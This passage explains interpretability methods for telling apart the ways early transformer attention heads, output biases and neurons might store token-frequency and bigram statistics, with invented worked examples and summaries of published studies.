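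### Heads that change roles

Early in training, the heads' complexity curves look alike. They gradually separate, and by the end heads of the same type have curves with similar shapes. Some differences in function appear surprisingly late. At step 8,500 of 50,000, after the stage in which previous-token heads begin to develop, several heads that later specialise still help to predict simple sequences. These include the two future previous-token heads and the future current-token and induction heads.

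At step 8,500, the seventh head of the first layer, counting from zero, helps complete words that the small vocabulary splits into pieces, such as "Fitzgerald" and "transient". By the end of training, these words are no longer among the predictions that worsen most without the head. It now matches brackets and supports a second-layer head that closes nested brackets.

Stored sequences can also move between layers. At step 8,500, a first-layer head helps predict "ago" in phrases like "one year ago". By the end of training, a second-layer head does this instead, while the first-layer head still completes words such as "Santiago". Wang and colleagues think that first-layer heads lose some simple sequences as they begin to supply information for more complicated ones in the second layer.

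A head's attention pattern at the end of training therefore doesn't reliably show what its weights stored during training. A previous-token head may have started by memorizing common sequences, and its OV circuit may retain traces of them. The timing also varies between training runs. Some of the additional models skipped the stage in which the whole model's complexity falls while previous-token heads develop, but they still ended up with at least one previous-token head.

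## Telling stored frequencies apart from other mechanisms

A head's attention pattern doesn't show what its weights hold, and a subnetwork that predicts bigrams doesn't show which of its weights hold the frequencies. To claim that an early head stores how often one token follows another, a researcher has to establish four things:

1. The head uses the current token. Its attention to its own position, multiplied by the size of the vector it writes for the token there, has to be substantial. Ferrando and colleagues warn that attention weights alone overlook the size of those vectors.
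2. What it writes for that token favours the tokens that follow it in the training text, by more than their general frequency would explain.
3. The model uses this output as a prediction, so that changing it changes what the model predicts after that token.
4. The counts in the training text are the cause, and different counts would have produced different weights.

### One pair of tokens and eight explanations

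In this invented example, a tokenizer splits "peanut" into "pean" and "ut", and "doughnut" into "doughn" and "ut". In the training text, "ut" occurs 1,000 times and "butter" follows it 200 times, a bigram probability of 0.20. "Butter" makes up only 0.05% of all tokens. Given the text "she bought pean ut butter and ate pean ut", a model assigns "butter" a logit 6 points above that of a typical token.

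A head in layer 0 could have stored those 6 points in its OV entry for "ut". It could also have stored, under "pean", that "butter" often comes two places later, which is a stored frequency but not a bigram. Six other mechanisms could produce the same prediction:

- The direct path could lead from "ut" to "butter".
- A neuron in the first MLP layer could respond to "ut" and raise "butter".
- A constant at the output could favour "butter" everywhere. This is hopeless for such a rare word, but plausible for "the" after "to".
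- A later head could count what followed "ut" earlier in the text.
- An early head could join "pean" and "ut" into one word, which later layers continue with "butter".
- A purely positional head could carry "pean" to the position of "ut", where a later MLP layer looks up the pair.

The table gives the change in the logit for "butter" that each explanation predicts if it accounts for all 6 points. The first two tests replace the final "ut" or the "pean" before it only in the suspected head's input, and keep that head's attention pattern fixed. The last test changes the text itself.

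| Source of the 6 points | Head receives "table" for "ut" | Head receives "doughn" for "pean" | Without the head's direct effect on the logits | Earlier "butter" becomes "soup" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head's entry for "ut" | −6 | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| Head's entry for "pean" | 0 | −6 | −6 | 0 |
| Direct path | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First MLP layer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant at the output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
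| Counting in the text | 0 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Joining the parts of a word | 0 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| Positional head and later lookup | 0 | −6 | 0 | 0 |

These tests can't tell the three rows of zeros apart, or distinguish joining from carrying. Telling them apart requires further measurements, starting with the output, where the evidence is most direct.

### Word frequency at the output

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, found a constant in BERT and GPT-2 that favours common words. The last LayerNorm in these models finishes by adding a trained vector b, its bias. The logit for a token is the dot product of the result with that token's vector w, so the bias contributes the same amount in every context:

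constant part of a token's logit = b · w

In GPT-2 small, this quantity has a rank correlation of 0.78 with the token's frequency in the training corpus. To measure its effect, the researchers averaged the model's predictions over 5,000 texts and computed the KL divergence between the average and the corpus's unigram frequencies. They then repeated this without the bias. They also measured perplexity on human-written text:

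| GPT-2 model | Divergence, with bias | Divergence, without | Perplexity, with bias | Perplexity, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.14 | 0.83 | 19.4 | 65.9 |
| Medium | 0.14 | 0.34 | 14.6 | 21.3 |
| Large | 0.14 | 0.17 | 12.7 | 13.6 |
| XL | 0.14 | 0.17 | 11.4 | 12.1 |

The low divergence with the bias in place isn't informative by itself, because any model that predicts well in each context will match the unigram frequencies on average. The change in divergence when the bias is removed is more informative. In GPT-2 small, removing the bias, which is 768 numbers, makes common words much too unlikely and rare words too likely. Removing it has little effect in the two largest models, so they presumably account for word frequency somewhere else.

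Removing the LayerNorm bias from BERT base raised the divergence from 0.20 to 0.39. Removing another output bias raised it only to 0.23, even though that bias has a separate number for every word in the vocabulary and so seems the natural place to store unigram frequencies. The component best suited to storing a statistic therefore isn't always the one that stores it. Likewise, the fact that bigrams would fit in the direct path doesn't prove they are stored there.

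Part of the frequency adjustment also varies with the text. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, looked for neurons in the last MLP layer of Pythia 410M that shift each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. They put the log frequencies of all tokens into a vector f and subtracted the mean. They then mean-ablated one neuron at a time and restored the part of the logits that lies along f:

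corrected logits = ablated logits + [ (original − ablated) · f / (f · f) ] × f

For an invented vocabulary of "the", "butter" and "zither", let f be (5, 0, −5), and suppose that ablating a neuron lowers the logit of "the" by 1 and that of "butter" by 0.3, and raises that of "zither" by 1. The fraction in the formula is 10/50 = 0.2, so the correction adds (1, 0, −1). Only the 0.3 drop for "butter" remains, and the rest of the neuron's effect was word frequency.

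The researchers found several neurons whose effect on the loss shrank substantially after this correction, and reported more of them in GPT-2 small and Pythia 1B. Neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M, for example, moves the predictions closer to the unigram frequencies by making common tokens less likely and rare ones more likely, because on average the model predicts common tokens even more often than they occur. Anyone searching for unigram frequencies by looking for neurons that promote common tokens would misread this one.

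These results may not carry over to newer designs in the same form. Llama models, for example, use RMSNorm, a variant of LayerNorm without a bias vector, so any such constant has to come from another component.

The findings affect how to read the bigram subnetworks from 2025. Chang and Bergen left the LayerNorm parameters outside their mask, so even an empty GPT-2 subnetwork keeps the output bias. In the retrained copy of GPT-2 small, the empty subnetwork's surprisals correlate at 0.680 with the bigram surprisals, the same as the full model's. Some of that correlation may come from unigram frequency supplied by the bias. A proposed test is to set the bias to zero and measure the correlation again, which would show how much.

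### Comparing tables in the weights with corpus counts

The direct path, the first MLP layer and the output constant all leave the logit unchanged in the four tests, but researchers can compute a table for each from the weights. They can get the MLP layer's row for "ut" by feeding in the embedding of "ut" alone and multiplying the output by the unembedding matrix.

Chen and colleagues ran the MLP version of this test on their artificial task. They fed the trigger's embedding directly into the second MLP layer. Early in training, the layer already gave the generic token the highest score. A proposed extension would do the same for the first MLP layer of a released model, using thousands of real bigrams. The input would be somewhat unnatural, because that layer normally also receives the output of the layer-0 heads.

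For a head, the table to check is the OV table. Elhage and colleagues read such tables from the weights of their small models, but systematically comparing the OV tables of early heads in a released model with the corpus's bigram counts is also a proposal. The comparison would need to account for common words. "The" follows a great many tokens, so if a head raises the logit of "the" after every token, its OV table will correlate with the bigram counts for almost any token.

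One remedy is to compare the OV row with how much more often each token follows "ut" than it occurs in general:

association of "butter" with "ut" = ln(0.20 / 0.0005) ≈ 6.0

For "the", the association might be close to zero even though the raw count is high. A second remedy is to remove the component along f from each row, as in the neuron study. The simplest control is to compare the row for "ut" with the successors of other, randomly chosen tokens. If the correlation is 0.50 with the successors of "ut" and 0.48 with those of the other tokens, the head has stored almost nothing specific to "ut".

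Even a correlation that survives these controls doesn't prove that a component stores frequencies. Any component that helps a model predict text will tend to make the actual next token more likely, and that token is often a frequent successor of the current one. The full Pythia 1B, which uses far more than the current token, still has a correlation of 0.632 with bigram surprisal. This problem mostly affects measurements made while a model processes text, and an OV table is less affected because computing it involves no context that could indicate the next token.

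### Changing what one head receives

To test whether a head uses the entry for "ut", one can record its attention pattern on the original text, then recompute its output with the value vector at the final position replaced by the one for "table". The head's queries and keys stay the same, and the direct path and the MLP layers still receive "ut" from the embedding, so any change in the logits comes from the head's OV circuit. Editing the text would also change the queries, the keys, and the input to the direct path and the MLP layers.

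If the head stores successors, the logit for "butter" should fall and the logit for a word that often follows "table", such as "cloth", should rise. A head that merely keeps activations in their usual range might also lower the logit for "butter" when it receives the wrong token, but there would be no reason to expect it to raise the logit for "cloth".

This test is a proposal for early heads and bigrams. The closest experiment redirected the attention of head L4H11 in GPT-2 small so that "pirate" appeared to follow "ninja". That experiment changed the attention pattern but kept the tokens the same, so it tests where the head gets its information but not what its OV circuit stores.

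Giving the head "doughn" in place of "pean" tests whether the prediction depends on two tokens. If "butter" becomes less likely and "shop" more likely, it does, and no bigram table can account for it. That result still wouldn't show that the head has stored anything. In the n-gram model that Svete and Cotterell built by hand, swapping the attended token changes the prediction completely, although the heads store no frequencies.

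A head that joins the parts of a split word and a positional head that carries any earlier token to a later lookup give identical results for "pean ut", but they differ on whole words. The positional head attends one place back in both "pean ut" and "red table", and its output affects both predictions. A head specialised in split words should attend strongly to the previous token only when the two tokens are parts of the same word. The token-pair scores in GPT-2 small's first layer suggest that some heads can make this distinction. Repeating the swap on matched sets of split and whole words would show whether the predictions depend on that ability, but this experiment is also only a proposal.

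### Direct effects and effects through later layers

A head that stores a next-token table could add it directly to the logits, while a carrier has to work through later layers. Ferrando and colleagues separate these routes for a simplified model with two layers, one head in each and no MLP layers. Leaving out the attention weights, and writing OV₁ and OV₂ for the two heads' OV circuits and x for the input embedding, the logits are

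x W_U + x OV₁ W_U + x OV₂ W_U + x OV₁ OV₂ W_U

The first term is the direct path, and the second and third are the direct effects of the two heads. In the fourth term, the second head transforms the first head's output, so Elhage and colleagues treat the pair as a *virtual attention head*. Subtracting the first head's output from the final residual stream, just before the unembedding, removes only that head's direct effect, the second term. The fourth term remains because the later layers have already run with the output in place.

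In a real model, subtracting a vector also changes the length of the residual stream, so the final LayerNorm rescales everything else. This effect can be large. Besides the frequency neurons, Stolfo and colleagues studied six neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small that write almost entirely into about a dozen of the stream's 768 directions, ones that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. These neurons have almost no direct effect on any particular logit, but they lengthen the stream, so LayerNorm shrinks all the logits and the model becomes less confident.

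The researchers measured this by mean-ablating each neuron on 25,600 tokens of web text, once normally and once with LayerNorm's scaling factor held at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two measurements didn't differ significantly. For the six special neurons, holding the factor constant removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. An experiment on an early head should therefore report results both with and without the factor held constant.

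One study has separated direct from indirect effects, but for neurons in the last layer. Separating them for early heads, and measuring the change in bigram predictions specifically, is a proposal.

A result of zero would rule out a table that the head adds directly to the logits, but the head could still store successors in a form that the first MLP layer converts into next-token vectors. A layer-0 head writes before that MLP layer runs, and Chang and Bergen found that the residual stream's main shift towards next-token vectors happens within the first layer as a whole. One sign of such storage would be that the head writes similar vectors for tokens with similar successors, such as "a" and "my", beyond the similarity their embeddings already have.

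### Contrary counts in the text

Counting in context is the easiest alternative to rule out, because a researcher controls the text. In the sentence about peanut butter, a statistical induction head like those in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* would count one "butter" after "ut". Changing the earlier "butter" to "soup" makes the counts 1 for "soup" and 0 for "butter", and repeating "pean ut soup" six times makes them 6 and 0. A stored table would still favour "butter" by the same amount. The text should not otherwise mention butter, since a copying head could copy it.

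Researchers have run this test on small models trained on artificial data. Bietti and colleagues gave each trigger character a new successor in every sequence, and Chen and colleagues made a generic token compete with the right answer. Chen and colleagues also report that when the text about Mary and John stops at "John gave a drink to", the four most likely next tokens in GPT-2 small, a released model, are "Mary", "them", "the" and "John". "Them" and "the" don't occur in the text, so the model plausibly keeps a general preference for such words after "to" alongside the evidence from the context, though this could partly be a unigram preference. Tracking how much a single early head contributes to "butter" as the contrary examples accumulate remains a proposal.

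Such an experiment should measure contributions to the logits, because the final probabilities include adjustments made at the output. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small 100 tokens of web text twice in a row. On the second pass, the model could copy the text, so it became much more confident, and a neuron that reduces confidence became more active. Preventing that neuron from rising above its first-pass average lowered the entropy of the predictions (how widely the model spreads its probability over tokens) by up to 70%. The probability of "soup" may therefore understate how strongly the model has picked up the new pattern.

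### Reading a mixed result

Real models are unlikely to match any single row of the table. Suppose the four tests on "pean ut" change the logit for "butter" by the following invented amounts:

| Test | Change |
|---|---|
| Head receives "table" for "ut" | −1.5 |
| Head receives "doughn" for "pean" | −2.0 |
| Without the head's direct effect | −1.4 |
| Earlier "butter" becomes "soup" | −0.3 |

The head's use of "ut" contributes about 1.5 points, nearly all of which seems to reach the logits directly. A stored bigram would have this effect, but the entry must also match the corpus counts. The head's use of "pean" contributes 2 points, but the direct effect is too small to include these as well, so most of this contribution must pass through later layers. That largely rules out a stored entry for "pean" and leaves joining or carrying as explanations. Counting plays a small part.

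About 2.2 of the original 6 points remain for the direct path, the first MLP layer and the output constant, and the weight tables can help divide those points among the three. This breakdown is only approximate. MLP layers and LayerNorm aren't linear, so two effects measured separately can add up to more or less than their joint effect. Later components may also compensate for a change.

If the first change had been 0 in a test without such compensation, this head would not be supplying the bigram for "ut", even if its attention were entirely positional. A result from one pair is also weak evidence about a head that might store thousands. A convincing study would run the tests on a large sample of frequent and rare pairs, and include pairs whose tokens have the same unigram frequencies but no association.

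### Altering the training data

The tests so far examine a finished model. Showing that particular counts caused particular weights requires changing the counts in the training data. The simplest experiment would replace "butter" with "jelly" in all 200 places where it follows "ut", train a second model from the same random starting weights, and compare the two models. If a head had stored the bigram, its entry for "jelly" should rise and its entry for "butter" should fall. If the head only carries tokens to a later lookup, the lookup should change while the head's OV circuit stays roughly the same.

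A more selective version would keep the bigram counts unchanged. The researcher replaces every "pean ut butter" in the corpus with "doughn ut butter", and every "doughn ut shop" with "pean ut shop". "Butter" and "shop" still follow "ut" exactly as often as before, so a bigram table shouldn't change, but a mechanism that uses the first part of the word should reverse its predictions.

Both versions of the test are still proposals for language models trained on natural text. Bietti and colleagues and Chen and colleagues set the frequencies themselves in artificial tasks, but they also restricted which components of their models could learn. For unigrams, Kobayashi and colleagues came close to the full test. They continued training GPT-2 small on abstracts of machine-learning papers and measured the output constant again. Its rank correlation with word frequencies in the abstracts rose from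 0.38 to 0.62, while its correlation with frequencies in the original corpus fell from 0.78 to 0.73. We would expect this shift if the model learned the stored frequencies from its training data.

Retraining complicates the comparison because the same job may be done by different heads in the two models. Each of the small attention-only models trained from several random starts had one current-token head, so it makes sense to match heads by what they do rather than by their number in the layer. Several pairs of training runs would be needed to tell the effect of the altered bigrams from ordinary variation.

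### Scores that depend on the ablation

Many of these tests remove part of the model and measure how much of a behaviour remains. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) show in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* how much the results depend on the details of the removal. They reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same combination of choices, such as whether to remove whole components or single connections, what to replace them with, and which tokens to do this at.

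Miller and colleagues mainly examine a set of GPT-2 heads that Wang and colleagues had identified for sentences like the one about Mary and John. Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside the set and reported that the set preserved 87% of the gap between the logits for the right and the wrong name. When Miller and colleagues cut individual connections instead of whole components, this percentage rose substantially, and its median was well over 100% in the version that best matched the original hypothesis. Replacing outputs with those from another text gave lower percentages than replacing them with averages. Ablating at every token, rather than only at tokens outside the specified positions, also lowered the percentages.

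The result also depends on whether researchers average the gaps before or after converting them to percentages. Suppose the gaps on two prompts are 4 and 0.5 in the full model, and 3 and 1 in the ablated one. Averaging the gaps first gives (3 + 1) / (4 + 0.5) = 89%, while averaging the two prompts' percentages gives (75% + 200%) / 2 = 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found that the two methods differed in the same direction on real data. They also found wide variation between prompts, so a set of heads can reproduce a behaviour on average while failing on many individual sentences.

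Miller and colleagues also studied a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a program, so its correct workings are known. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection gives a head only positional information. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection counts as necessary, but resampling replaces it with identical information from the same position in another text, so the connection counts as irrelevant. An earlier evaluation had concluded that three automatic search methods failed to recover the full circuit. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to search for the circuit and to define the correct one, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

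An analysis can miss stored bigrams in a similar way. Suppose a researcher mean-ablates a layer-0 head in a model that uses RoPE, averaging over texts that all end in "to". If the head attends only to its own position, it writes the same vector at every "to", so its average output equals its actual output. The ablation then changes nothing, even if the head has stored a perfect list of what follows "to". The sentences about Mary and John always end in "to", so they are a poor basis for concluding that a head has no role in bigrams. The texts used to compute the average need to vary the current token.

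### What a trained mask can and can't settle

A trained mask avoids some of these choices because it sets all weights outside the subnetwork to zero. But training a mask can produce a good bigram predictor even from random layers, so a head may be in a subnetwork because of a function that masking created. Chang and Bergen acknowledge that one could regard their method as too strong a probe.

A head's absence from the mask is just as hard to interpret, because the head could still hold bigrams that the first MLP layer also holds. Chang and Bergen distinguish a subnetwork that is sufficient for a behaviour from one that is *complete*, meaning that it includes every weight that could affect the behaviour under some ablation of the rest. Testing every ablation is impossible in practice, and they say their subnetworks aren't necessarily complete, because other weights may be able to produce the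 same bigrams. The sparsity penalty also makes the mask less likely to include a second copy of the same bigrams.

The mask is more useful for choosing which heads to test. One proposed experiment would check whether the value and output weights in Pythia 1B's subnetwork store bigrams or only keep the activations in their usual form. It would replace each head's output with its average over many current tokens and leave the rest of the subnetwork unchanged. If the heads only keep the activations in their usual form, the bigram correlation should hardly fall. A large fall would show that the heads pass on something specific to the current token. The natural next test would then be to swap the current token in the input to one head at a time in the full model.
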